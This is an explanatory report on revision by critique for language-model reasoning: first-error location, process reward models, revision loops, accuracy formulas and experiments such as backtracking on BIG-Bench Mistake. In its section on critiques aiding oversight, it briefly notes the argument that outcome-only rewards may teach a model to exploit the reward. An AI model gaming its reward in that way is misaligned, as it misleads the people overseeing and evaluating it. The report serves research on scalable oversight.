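# Using step critiques to revise faulty reasoning

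## How a critique becomes a revision

When a large language model works through a hard problem in writing, its argument can fail at a single step. Revision by critique is a family of methods for finding and correcting that step. One model writes a step-by-step solution. A second model, or the same one with a different prompt, looks for the first wrong step and explains the error. The first model then uses that explanation to write a new solution. Researchers have applied these methods to school mathematics, competition problems, program code and written proofs, sometimes to improve a finished model's answers and sometimes to train a new model. The main alternative is simpler and uses a verifier that scores the solution without giving reasons.

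### Traces, steps and the first error

A *trace* is the written sequence of reasoning steps that leads to an answer, and the *solver* is the model that writes it. Take the question of how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, and suppose the solver produces this trace:

> Step 1. 100 ÷ 2 = 50, so 50 of the integers are divisible by 2.
> Step 2. 100 ÷ 3 is a little over 33, so 33 are divisible by 3.
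> Step 3. 50 + 33 = 83, so 83 are divisible by 2 or 3.
> Step 4. The answer is 83.

Real traces rarely come with numbered steps, so somebody has to decide where each step ends. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study that set the pattern for much later work, trained their solver to put each step on a new line. Most later researchers have cut at blank lines, which can split a derivation or a piece of code. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, cut only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had a language model move the breaks so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning. Where the steps are divided limits how precisely a critic can locate an error. If Steps 2 and 3 formed one paragraph, a solver told that the paragraph contained an error would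 have to guess whether the count of 33 or the addition was wrong.

The *first error* is the earliest step that is wrong given the steps before it. In the example, this is Step 3. Its arithmetic is correct, but the sum counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice because they are divisible by both 2 and 3. The right answer is 67. Step 4 follows correctly from Step 3, so one could defend calling it either right or wrong. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by asking only for the earliest error. ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions, asks a model for the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound.

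Even experts can disagree about where the earliest error is. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and kept a solution only when three of at most five annotators chose the same location, which meant discarding about 30% of the solutions. The first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes between placing the error too late (a soundness mistake) and placing it too early (a completeness mistake). Flagging Step 4 would leave the double count uncorrected, while flagging Step 2 would cast doubt on a correct count.

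A trace can also contain an error and still end in the right answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems contained an error. Open models from 2024 or earlier wrote all of these solutions. Checking the final answer is therefore a poor substitute for checking the reasoning, particularly on hard problems.

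### Numbers and reasons

A *verifier* is anything that judges a solution or its steps. At minimum, it returns a *verdict* that the whole solution is right or wrong. A process reward model also gives each step a *step score*. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines this score as the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, so multiplying the scores gives the probability that every step is correct.

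Lightman and colleagues built such a model from human labels. Their workers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions, and the model learned to predict the label at the end of each step. It scores every step of a finished trace in one pass. For the divisibility trace, the scores might be 0.99, 0.98, 0.12 and 0.97 (the figures are invented), with a product of about 0.11. The last score is high because Step 4 would be correct if 83 were right. That score is unreliable in practice, since Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake, and a model trained on their labels has to extrapolate to later steps.

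Human labels are expensive, so later teams have often replaced them with sampling. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model complete the solution many times from each step and recorded how often it reached the known answer. This measures the model's chance of reaching the answer from a step, which differs slightly from whether the step is correct. A model continuing from Step 3 might correct for the overlap and still reach the answer, so a wrong step can score above zero. Zhao and colleagues saw this often enough to adjust for it by comparing the success rate after each step with the rate before it.

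A *critic* is a verifier that explains its judgement in words, and the text it writes is a *critique*. Most critics write the reasons before the judgement. A language model generates text one token at a time, so a label can depend on the rationale only if the rationale comes first. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains verifiers in three increasingly detailed output formats: a Yes or No for the whole solution, a label for each step, and a short rationale followed by a label for each step. GenPRM scores a step by the probability of the word "Yes" given the problem, the steps so far, its rationale and the output of any code it ran as a check. With 7 billion parameters, it reached an average F1 score of 75.2 on ProcessBench, where F1 balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones. A model of the same size, trained on the same data to give only the label, reached 60.0. Most of the improvement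 came from the verbal reasoning rather than the code.

Writing reasons makes the critic a better judge, but the solver may not need to see them. A system could let its critic reason at length, discard the text and pass on only a number. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRIDE* that an earlier training method, TANGO, does this. To show that a critique helps the solver, a study has to separate the benefit of reading the reasons from the benefit of better judgments.

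Critiques also help people who oversee AI systems, because they are easier to check than scores. A reviewer needs only a few seconds to check the claim that Step 3 counts the multiples of 6 twice, but has to redo the work to check a score of 0.12. Zheng and colleagues connect error-finding to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that approach or exceed human ability. Saunders and colleagues had already trained models to write critiques for human evaluators in 2022. Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding only outcomes may teach a model to exploit the reward, while step-level supervision favours reasoning that people can follow and endorse.

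### Five messages about one error

The table shows five messages that a solver could receive about the divisibility trace.

| Message | Content in the example | Left for the solver to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The solution is wrong." | Where the error is, what it is, how to repair it |
| Step scores | 0.99, 0.98, 0.12, 0.97 | What is wrong with Step 3, and how far to trust the low score |
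| Location | "The first error is in Step 3." | What is wrong with Step 3 |
| Location and explanation | "The first error is in Step 3. Adding 50 and 33 counts every multiple of 6 twice." | How to correct the count |
| Location, explanation and suggested fix | The same, then: "Count the multiples of 6 up to 100 and subtract that number from 83." | The count of 16 and the subtraction |

A row of step scores carries nearly the same information as the location of the first error. Zhao and colleagues label each step by whether its score falls below 0.5, and the first step that does is the location. This conversion loses the degree of doubt. Giving the location therefore adds information to a verdict or to a single score for the whole solution, but it mostly restates a full row of step scores in plainer words. Only an experiment can show whether a solver benefits as much from "0.12" as from "Step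 3 is wrong."

An explanation of an error gives the solver information that the error's location does not. If the solver learns only that Step 3 is wrong, it may add 50 and 33 again, get 83 again, and have some reason to think the critic is mistaken. The critic flagged the right step, but the revision fails because the error isn't in the addition. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two faulty attempts to solve 2*x* + 5 = 13. One solver moves the 5 across with the wrong sign and writes 2*x* = 13 + 5, and another skips straight to *x* = 3. Both steps receive a score of 0.2, but the written feedback identifies a sign mistake in the first and missing algebra in the second.

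They support the illustration with a bound from information theory. A reward can convey no more information about the right reasoning than its own entropy, which is at most one bit for a right-or-wrong reward. The bound is correct, but it only limits how much a message can convey. A critic's longer message may be false, and a solver that can find the overlap just by looking at Step 3 doesn't need the explanation. How much the explanation helps therefore depends on both the critic and the solver.

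A suggested fix can also give away the answer. If the critic had written "subtract 16 to get 67", the solver would only have needed to copy it, and any gain would reflect the critic's ability to solve the problem. Some prompts are designed to prevent this, such as the one in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025), which asks the critic to recommend corrections but forbids it to give the actual answer.

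In practice, critiques tend to combine all these elements. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, give a typical example. The problem asks how many positive integers satisfy *x*² + 4*x* + 4 < 20. The solver rewrites the condition as (*x* + 2)² < 16 and ends with the answer 5. The critique marks the first step correct and the second wrong, explains that the left side is factored properly but the bound has changed, and supplies the correct inequality, (*x* + 2)² < 20. It also states that the correct count is 2, and the revised solution then gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues ask their critics for more detail: a description of the defect, the steps it affects, a severity rating from neutral to fatal, and a quotation from the trace as evidence.

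A mixture of this kind may work well, but its success cannot show which part helped. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, contrasts two critiques of a solution that, like the divisibility trace, counts something twice. The vague critique calls the answer incorrect and recommends another counting approach; the solver drops a sound strategy and makes a new mistake. The specific critique confirms Steps 1 to 4, identifies the double-counted element in Step 5 and tells the solver to subtract 1, and the solver gets the right answer. The example does not isolate the effect of any one part, because the critiques differ in how they locate the error, explain it and suggest a fix, and the vague one also gives bad advice.

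### The loop and its design choices

Chen also gives the procedure in a compact form that fits most systems:

1. **Solve.** The solver reads the problem and writes a trace.
2. **Critique.** The critic reads the problem and the current trace and writes a critique.
3. **Stop or revise.** If the critique reports no error, the loop returns the current trace. Otherwise the solver writes a new trace with the problem, the old trace and the critique in view.
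4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the solver has made *R* revisions, then return the last trace.

On the divisibility problem, the solver might first answer 83. The critic explains the double count, and the solver subtracts 16 and answers 67. The critic then finds nothing wrong, so the loop ends. With *R* = 1, the loop would have ended one call sooner, before the critic could check the revision.

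Xi and colleagues use notation that distinguishes the variants, with *x* for the problem, *y* for the old trace and *c* for the critique. A solver that is given all three is revising on a critique. One that is given only *x* and *y* is doing what they call direct refinement, often known as self-correction. One that is given only *x* is *resampling*, or trying again from scratch. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the value of the critique, and comparing either with the third shows whether seeing the old attempt helped.

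Revision methods differ in how much of the old trace they rewrite. Chen's solver rewrites the whole solution but is told to keep the steps that the critic approved. In STRIDE, a training method, the solver receives the steps up to the flagged one, corrects that step and continues from there. In the example, it would keep the counts of 50 and 33 and redo only the addition. Resuming this way produces less text and protects good work, but if the critic flags a step after the real error, that error sits in the part the solver keeps. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by also restarting from every earlier step. They also do this because a correct step can still be a poor choice that leads to trouble later.

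Methods differ in how much of the earlier work they keep for each revision. In Xi and colleagues' definition, each revision depends on every earlier trace and critique. *A-ProS* (2026), a programming system that allows four attempts, likewise keeps the full record of failed programs and debugging hints. Chen's algorithm passes on only the latest trace and critique. There is evidence that models stay close to earlier attempts they can see. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared retries in which small code models could see their failed program with retries from a clean start. Seeing the program raised the similarity between consecutive attempts by 0.30 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the share of near-identical retries from 2–14% to 33–68%.

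Deleting the earlier dialogue does not always help, though. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models exact reports on texts that had to meet checkable constraints, such as a fixed word count. When the researchers kept only the current draft and report, the rate at which models stopped repeating themselves changed, but final success did not reliably rise. The tasks involve little reasoning, so the result applies only loosely to mathematical traces.

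Deciding when to stop is harder than it looks in the algorithm, because the decision depends on a critic that can err in two ways. If it misses an error, the loop returns a flawed trace. If it raises a false alarm, the solver revises a correct solution and may turn a right answer into a wrong one (a *harmful flip*). Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on Hard2Verify, a set of competition-mathematics solutions with human labels for every step. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, caught 62.5% of the wrong steps, and the annotators had accepted about 18% of the steps it flagged. GPT-5.4 was better balanced, with precision and recall both around 80%.

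Capping the number of rounds limits the damage, and the early rounds seem to bring most of the benefit. With GenPRM as critic and Gemma 3 12B as solver, Zhao and colleagues saw accuracy on a set of competition problems rise from 66.9% to 74.0% after one revision, then to 76.2% and 76.9% with further rounds. They did not report how much the solver would have gained from the same number of fresh attempts.

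The last choice is whether critic and solver should be one model. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, train a single model to follow each step with a brief justification and a correct-or-incorrect label before it writes the next step. They argue that a separate verifier delivers feedback late and complicates deployment. But a model that overlooked the multiples of 6 while solving may overlook them again while checking. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that a model revising its own output repeatedly gained almost nothing after the first pass. Adding a second model's answer did not produce lasting gains either, although the two models erred on different questions about 30% of the time. That experiment passed answers between models rather than critiques, so it did not test what a separate critic could contribute, whether a stronger general model or one trained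 to critique, as in REFINER and its successors.

### Ranking instead of revising

A verifier can also be useful without any revision. In *best-of-N*, the solver writes *N* independent solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues tested their process reward model only in this way. The model chose from 1,860 solutions per problem and picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of a sample of problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

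Suppose the solver attempts the divisibility problem four times and counts the multiples of 6 twice in three of them. Ranking succeeds if the one sound trace scores above the other three, and it doesn't require anyone to explain the error. If all four attempts share the mistake, ranking returns 83 however the verifier scores them, whereas a revision can reach an answer that none of the attempts contained. However, a revision can also make a correct solution wrong, while ranking can only fail to select it.

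Ranking also depends less on how well the scores are calibrated. A verifier that scores every solution too low still puts them in the same order, but it would trigger needless revisions in a loop with a cut-off at 0.5. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such loops, in which a low score triggers a return to an earlier step.

It is easy to compare ranking and revision unfairly, because *N* is often large and *R* is usually small. *AgentV-RL* (2026) tests its verifiers in both roles with one fixed solver. For ranking, every verifier judges the same 128 solutions per problem. For revision, every verifier starts from the same first attempt, drawn from those 128. This setup allows a clean comparison between verifiers, but it does not equalize the compute used for ranking and revising.

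A score is enough for ranking and can even drive a revision loop, so a written critique is worth the extra effort only if it improves the revision more than a score would. A clean test of what the error's location and its explanation each add to a score would keep the solver, the failed attempt and the budget fixed and change only the feedback.

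## When a critique should help, by calculation

We can calculate how large an improvement such a test could find and when a critique would do harm. The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source experiment is named.

### Accuracy after one round

Let *p* be the solver's initial accuracy. The critic flags a share *d* of the wrong solutions and a share *f* of the right ones, and the solver revises only the flagged ones. A revision fixes a flagged wrong solution with probability *r* and breaks a flagged right one with probability *h*. A solution that starts right stays right unless it meets both a false alarm and a damaging revision, which happens with probability *fh*. A solution that starts wrong ends right if the critic catches it and the solver fixes it, which happens with probability *dr*. Therefore

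> accuracy after one round = *p*(1 − *fh*) + (1 − *p*)*dr*

With *p* = 0.6, *d* = 0.7, *f* = 0.1, *r* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.3, accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.694. If the solver receives only a verdict on the same solutions, and this lowers *r* to 0.25, accuracy still rises to 0.652. More than half of the gain therefore comes from knowing which solutions to redo, and the rest of the critique adds about four percentage points.

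Give the same critic and solver easier problems, with *p* = 0.95 and *r* back at 0.4, and accuracy falls to 0.9355. There are few wrong solutions left to fix and many right ones to break. Revision helps only when (1 − *p*)*dr* > *pfh*, or equivalently when

> *p* < *dr* / (*dr* + *fh*)

The break-even accuracy is 0.903 with the full critique and 0.854 with the verdict alone. If a solver's accuracy is between those two values, the loop helps only with the full critique.

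Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for any extra model call. The share of wrong answers corrected must be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the share of right answers corrupted, which is 3 times at an accuracy *p* of 75% and 19 times at 95%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. The formula can also predict a large benefit from revision. In a chemistry task in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), 22% of the claims started wrong, the checker caught 82% of those, and regeneration repaired 97% of those caught. With negligible harm to correct claims, the formula gives a final error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was about 4%.

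One can also state the condition in terms of the critic's precision, the share of flagged solutions that really are wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) proves that replacing flagged answers raises accuracy only if precision exceeds *h*/(*r* + *h*), which is 43% in the example. The same critic has 82% precision when *p* = 0.6 but only 27% when *p* = 0.95. The threshold was much higher in Hegde's own case, because LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, repaired so few answers and damaged so many that the detector needed 85.9% precision. The detector had 87.6%, and the system answered 8 more of the 1,319 questions correctly. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only 66.

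The formula describes a finished experiment exactly, but using it to predict a new one assumes that the rates will be the same. Reitich estimated the rates on generated arithmetic problems and used them to predict accuracy on new samples. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of difficulties stayed the same, and by 7.1 points when the new sample contained only one level of difficulty. Using separate rates for each level reduced the larger error to 3.8 points.

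A designer also can't adjust the rates one at a time. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found a trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones when its prompts or examples changed a model's behaviour. A critic that catches more errors may also start catching harder ones, so *r* can fall as *d* rises.

### Slips and misconceptions

The formula takes *r* as given, but a critique that locates or explains the error could change it. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the solver gets each step right with probability 0.9, and the first error is at Step 6. If the solver restarts, it must get all ten steps right, which has probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If it keeps the first five steps, it only has to get the other five right, and the probability rises to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

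This calculation treats the error as a *slip*, which the solver would probably not repeat on a second try, whereas a *misconception* recurs. If the solver repeats the same mistake at Step 6 nine times in ten, resuming succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.07. If an explanation raises the chance of getting that step right to 0.8, the probability of success rises to 0.52. The table also includes the case where the solver reads the explanation but rewrites everything.

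| Chance of a correct revision | Slip | Misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Restart with the explanation | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Resume at Step 6 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Resume at Step 6 with the explanation | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Resuming multiplies the chance of success by about 1.7 in both columns, because the solver doesn't have to redo the five steps it already got right. The explanation multiplies it by eight for the misconception and, by assumption, has no effect for the slip. Location should therefore be enough for slips, while explanation should matter for misconceptions. The backtracking experiment in the next section tests the prediction about slips.

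The calculation assumes that, given a correct beginning, the chance of getting a step right does not depend on the other steps or on the failed attempt. The misconception column relaxes this assumption only for Step 6. It also assumes the solver gains nothing from learning that its old Step 6 was wrong. If only two continuations were plausible, ruling one out would help as much as an explanation.

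The critic must also locate the error accurately. A flag two steps early does little harm, since resuming at Step 4 still succeeds with probability 0.48. A late flag leaves the error in place, so in this model the revision always fails. If late flags are the critic's only mistakes, resuming beats restarting for a slip only when more than 59% of flags are on time.

Some evidence suggests that many real errors recur. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when a majority vote over repeated samples gave a wrong answer, the wrong samples often all agreed. This somewhat overstates how often errors recur, since a vote is most likely to fail where one wrong answer is common. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the values in question templates and found that failures were concentrated on a few values, where they persisted across samples. In one example of a repeated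 failure, a model takes a cup to hold 16 teaspoons instead of 48.

The balance may also shift as solvers improve. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors of GPT-3.5, an old model, but only 22% of those of the stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, in problem setup or logic. If so, explanations should become more valuable with better solvers, although the base-rate effect also makes revision riskier. However, a calculation mistake can recur and a logical one can be a slip, so these categories only approximate the distinction between slips and recurring errors.

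Some failures may have no correct steps to resume from. Hegde estimates that at most 16% of LLaMA-2-7B-chat's failures contained a correct beginning worth keeping. But that estimate counts only false equations as errors. The divisibility trace contains no false equations, because 50 + 33 is 83, so it would fall in the other 84% even though its first two steps are sound. The true share of resumable failures could be considerably higher.

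A model may also struggle to explain its own misconceptions. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* notes that more sampling can leave a systematic error unchanged, and self-critique has a similar limit. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) models a solver and critic with shared blind spots, and assumes that the critic's repeated evaluations are independent given those blind spots. Under that assumption, further rounds of self-critique add no independent evidence of correctness beyond what the shared failure structure allows. In the notation above, *d* may be lowest for the errors that most need explaining.

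### Language feedback compared with reward

Learning theorists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which an agent makes repeated attempts and learns from what it is told. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider an agent that chooses an action in each round, receives feedback in words, and never sees its reward. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best action every time. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which includes the true one, and each hypothesis describes the task fully enough to determine both the rewards and the feedback. The main theorem has three assumptions:

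1. Given a hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward of any action.
2. The agent has a *hypothesis verifier*, which assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each combination of action, feedback and hypothesis. The loss is zero if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback.
3. The feedback is unbiased: if a hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis has a lower expected loss on the feedback it generates.

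Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*. For a tolerance ε, this is the length of the longest sequence of actions that can each still reveal something new, at some tolerance ε′ ≥ ε. An action qualifies if there are two hypotheses whose predicted rewards for it differ by more than ε′, although one fits the feedback that the other would generate on all earlier actions, with a total excess loss of at most ε′². Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that the feedback contradicts. Its regret after *T* rounds is at most of order

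> *T*<sup>3/4</sup> × (log *N*)<sup>1/4</sup> × √(transfer eluder dimension)

up to logarithmic factors, where *N* is the number of hypotheses needed to cover the whole set at a resolution that depends on *T*. When the dimension and *N* stay bounded, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

They apply the measure to an example close to this report's subject. An agent must find a hidden sequence of *L* reasoning steps, choosing each from a finite set *S*, and earns a reward only if every step is right. The bounds hold for ε < 1/(2*L*), and the last column gives them for ten steps with ten candidates each, ignoring constants.

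| Feedback | Bound on the dimension | Ten steps, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | O(\|*S*\|<sup>*L*</sup>) | 10,000,000,000 |
| Index of the first wrong step | O(\|*S*\|*L*) | 100 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | O(*L*) | 10 |
| The whole solution | O(1) | 1 |

Locating the error gives the largest improvement. Xu and colleagues label the second row "explanation", but the message contains only an index, so the table has no entry for an explanation without a fix. By the same calculation, an explanation that left two candidates for each step instead of ten would reduce the 100 to about 20.

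The ten-billion-fold range applies to an agent that starts with no idea which steps are plausible. If a solver instead gets each step right with probability 0.9, and its errors are slips, it needs 2.9 fresh attempts on average to solve a ten-step problem, or 2.1 if it can always resume at the first error. The gap grows exponentially with the length of the solution, and at a hundred steps the averages are about 37,600 and 12. Knowing exactly where the first error is should therefore matter far more for long proofs than for school problems.

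A second result compares feedback with reward in general. Xu and colleagues call feedback *discriminative* if the verifier can distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, to a degree that matches the difference. The squared difference in reward must be at most a constant times the expected excess loss. For such feedback, with the loss scaled by that constant, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the corresponding dimension for learning from reward. By this measure, feedback that contains the verdict and something more is therefore no harder to learn from than the verdict alone.

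These are worst-case upper bounds, and the dimension does not give a lower bound. It can be infinite for a trivial problem, such as one where the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the other rewards. The theorem also does not cover systematically misleading critiques. If the verifier's expected loss for the true hypothesis can exceed the minimum by Δ, the bound gains a term proportional to *T*√Δ, so it no longer guarantees that average regret vanishes.

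*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) comes closer to calculating the value of an explanation. An agent must discover *K* hidden requirements from a list of *H* candidates. If feedback can only refute the set of requirements under test, the bound on the search grows in proportion to *H*, up to logarithmic factors and the effort each test takes. If feedback can also name a violated requirement, *K*/*p*<sub>ext</sub> replaces *H* in the bound, where *p*<sub>ext</sub> is a lower limit on the chance that informative feedback yields a missing true requirement. With 1,000 candidates, five requirements and *p*<sub>ext</sub> = 0.5, this factor falls from 1,000 to 10.

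This second bound assumes that every requirement the agent extracts is true, and both bounds assume that the detector never rejects a set of requirements that still allows a best solution. Since real feedback is less reliable, the algorithm tests each named requirement before adopting it. In experiments with corrupted names, this performed better than adopting each one immediately, as long as the detector stayed reliable. A solver that checks a critique before acting on it follows the same principle.

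### Repeated rounds

The one-round formula also predicts what happens if the loop continues. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, write CL for the probability that a right answer survives a round and CS for the probability that a wrong one becomes right. If both stay constant, accuracy after *t* rounds is

> Acc<sub>*t*</sub> = Upp − α<sup>*t*</sup>(Upp − Acc<sub>0</sub>), with Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS

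In the notation used here, CL = 1 − *fh* and CS = *dr*, so the limit Upp is the break-even accuracy. With the earlier numbers, a solver that starts at 0.6 reaches 0.694, 0.759 and 0.804 over three rounds and approaches 0.903. A solver that starts at 0.95 falls towards the same value, because the limit does not depend on initial accuracy. If right answers never change, as with a perfect verifier, accuracy converges to 100% for any CS above zero.

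Yang and colleagues first derived the equation for a single question, assuming that the model sees only its latest answer and that all wrong answers to the question are equally easy to fix. To extend the result to a whole dataset, they also assumed that the average CL and CS do not change between rounds. They compared the predicted curves with five rounds of self-correction by eight models on eight datasets and found a close fit. However, the models are now old. The prompt also only repeated the question, so the experiment did not test revision based on a written critique.

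The constant-rate assumption would fail if the wrong answers included both slips and misconceptions. Suppose they are initially split equally between the two, and each round fixes half of the slips and 6% of the misconceptions. CS then falls from 0.28 in the first round to 0.21 in the second, because most of the remaining errors are misconceptions. The rate of harm can also change between rounds. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that harmful flips became more frequent with repeated revision of open-ended answers, and that accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds.

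In the loop with GenPRM as critic, described earlier, accuracy rose by 7.1, 2.2 and 0.7 points in successive rounds. Each gain is about 31% of the one before, as the equation predicts, and the implied limit is about 77%. Two different explanations fit this curve equally well. Each round may have fixed 53% of the wrong answers and broken 16% of the right ones, as the equation implies if read literally. Or revision may have broken nothing and fixed 69% of the fixable errors each round, with 23% of the problems permanently out of reach. The remedy is fewer harmful revisions in the first case and better explanations or a stronger solver in the second. Distinguishing the two requires a record of which answers each round fixed and which it broke.

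## What the location of the first error is worth

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave a revision procedure the location of the first error and let the solver, Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 Unicorn, resume from there. They counted the answers the procedure fixed separately from those it broke.

### Resuming from the true location

The experiment needed traces with reliable labels, so Tyen and colleagues built a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake. It holds 2,186 PaLM 2 traces from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, evaluating multistep arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets (the "Dyck languages" task). The tasks are artificial, but their errors are unambiguous. In one trace, the solver drops the word "hypochlorite" from its list at the fourth step.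 For each task except the brackets, at least three people marked the first wrong step in 300 traces, 255 with wrong answers and 45 with right ones, and their agreement was almost perfect. A program labelled most of the bracket traces.

The procedure, called *backtracking*, has five steps:

1. The solver writes a trace at temperature 0, which means that it always takes the most probable continuation.
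2. The procedure looks up the label. If the trace contains no error, it stays as it is.
3. Otherwise the procedure deletes the flagged step and everything after it, and the solver writes eight new versions of that step at temperature 1, which makes less probable text more likely.
4. The procedure picks a version that differs from the original.
5. The solver writes the rest of the trace at temperature 0.

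The solver receives only the problem and the steps before the error, with no indication that it made a mistake or that an earlier attempt exists. As a control, Tyen and colleagues ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen location.

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers broken: true location | Right answers broken: random location |
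|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Giving the solver the true location of the first error fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as giving it a random location. The ratio was highest on the bracket task, where the long traces make a lucky guess unlikely. A random location still helps sometimes, because it may fall on or before the error and give the solver another chance. The figures for right answers that became wrong are less certain, because most tasks had only 45 right answers. At that size, the difference between 11.1% and 15.6% is two traces.

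Even a perfect locator can cause harmful flips, because a trace can reach the right answer despite a real error. Backtracking from the true location leaves sound traces alone, so every right answer it lost came from such a trace. Such traces were common. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 traces contained an error, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from faulty reasoning.

Backtracking on the shuffled-objects task helps only a solver whose initial accuracy is below about 87%, according to the break-even formula. Tyen and colleagues make the same point with two examples, in which accuracy would rise from 50% to 68.6% but fall from 99% to 92.8%.

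They also simulated imperfect locators, which gave the true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. For most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers fixed exceeded the percentage of right answers broken once the locator was correct about 60 to 70% of the time. This threshold is often a useful rough guide, but it treats right and wrong answers as equally common. If a solver is right 90% of the time, the percentage fixed has to be nine times the percentage broken for revision to break even. Of the five tasks, only arithmetic would meet that condition, even with the true location.

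The results only partly confirm the prediction that location is enough for slips. Even with the true location, between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The solver also often repeated the flagged step word for word at temperature 1, as one would expect of a misconception, so the procedure rejected exact repeats. *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) explains that the goal was a significantly different alternative to a step already known to lead to a wrong result. The true-location condition therefore used information about both where to resume and which step not to repeat. No condition had the solver start over, so the experiment cannot show how much resuming gains over resampling.

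The experiment also can't show anything about explanations, since no condition included one. An explanation of what was wrong with the old step might have helped the solver fix more answers, or it might have had no effect. The design does isolate the value of the location, which a written critique can't do if it also describes the error.

### When the location is not enough

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested resumption on much harder problems while preparing data for a training method. They chose 334 Olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed in all 128 attempts. The model then compared its failed trace with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and proposed a replacement. The researchers counted how many problems it solved at least once in 32 further attempts from different starting points.

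| Starting point | Problems solved, out of 334 |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 31 |
| Just after the faulty step | 29 |
| Just after a replacement step, written with the reference solution in view | 80 |
| Just after a replacement step, written without the reference solution | 47 |

Resuming before the error did no better than starting over, and perhaps slightly worse. A shortage of earlier work to keep doesn't explain this, because more than 60% of first errors in the failed traces that Yang and colleagues examined came after the fiftieth step.

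Much of the difference from the PaLM 2 results comes from how the problems were selected. A model that fails a problem 128 times is probably not making slips, and by the earlier calculation, resuming has only a 7% chance of success when the error is a misconception. The correct steps may also have committed the solver to an approach it could not complete. The error locations are less reliable than human labels, since a 4-billion-parameter model chose them. Still, the replacement step more than doubled the number of problems solved from the same position. That step corrects the error without explaining it, and much of its value came from the reference solution, which a solver would not ordinarily have.

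### How well critics find the first error

In 2023, locating the error was the weak part of the loop. GPT-4, the best model that Tyen and colleagues tested, gave the right location, or correctly reported no error, for 52.87% of traces when it judged each step separately, and for 39.80% when it read the whole trace and named one location. But each extra judgement is another chance of a false alarm. On bracket traces without errors, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% with one judgement of the whole trace to 79% with a yes or no for each step, and to 14% when it also reasoned about each step.

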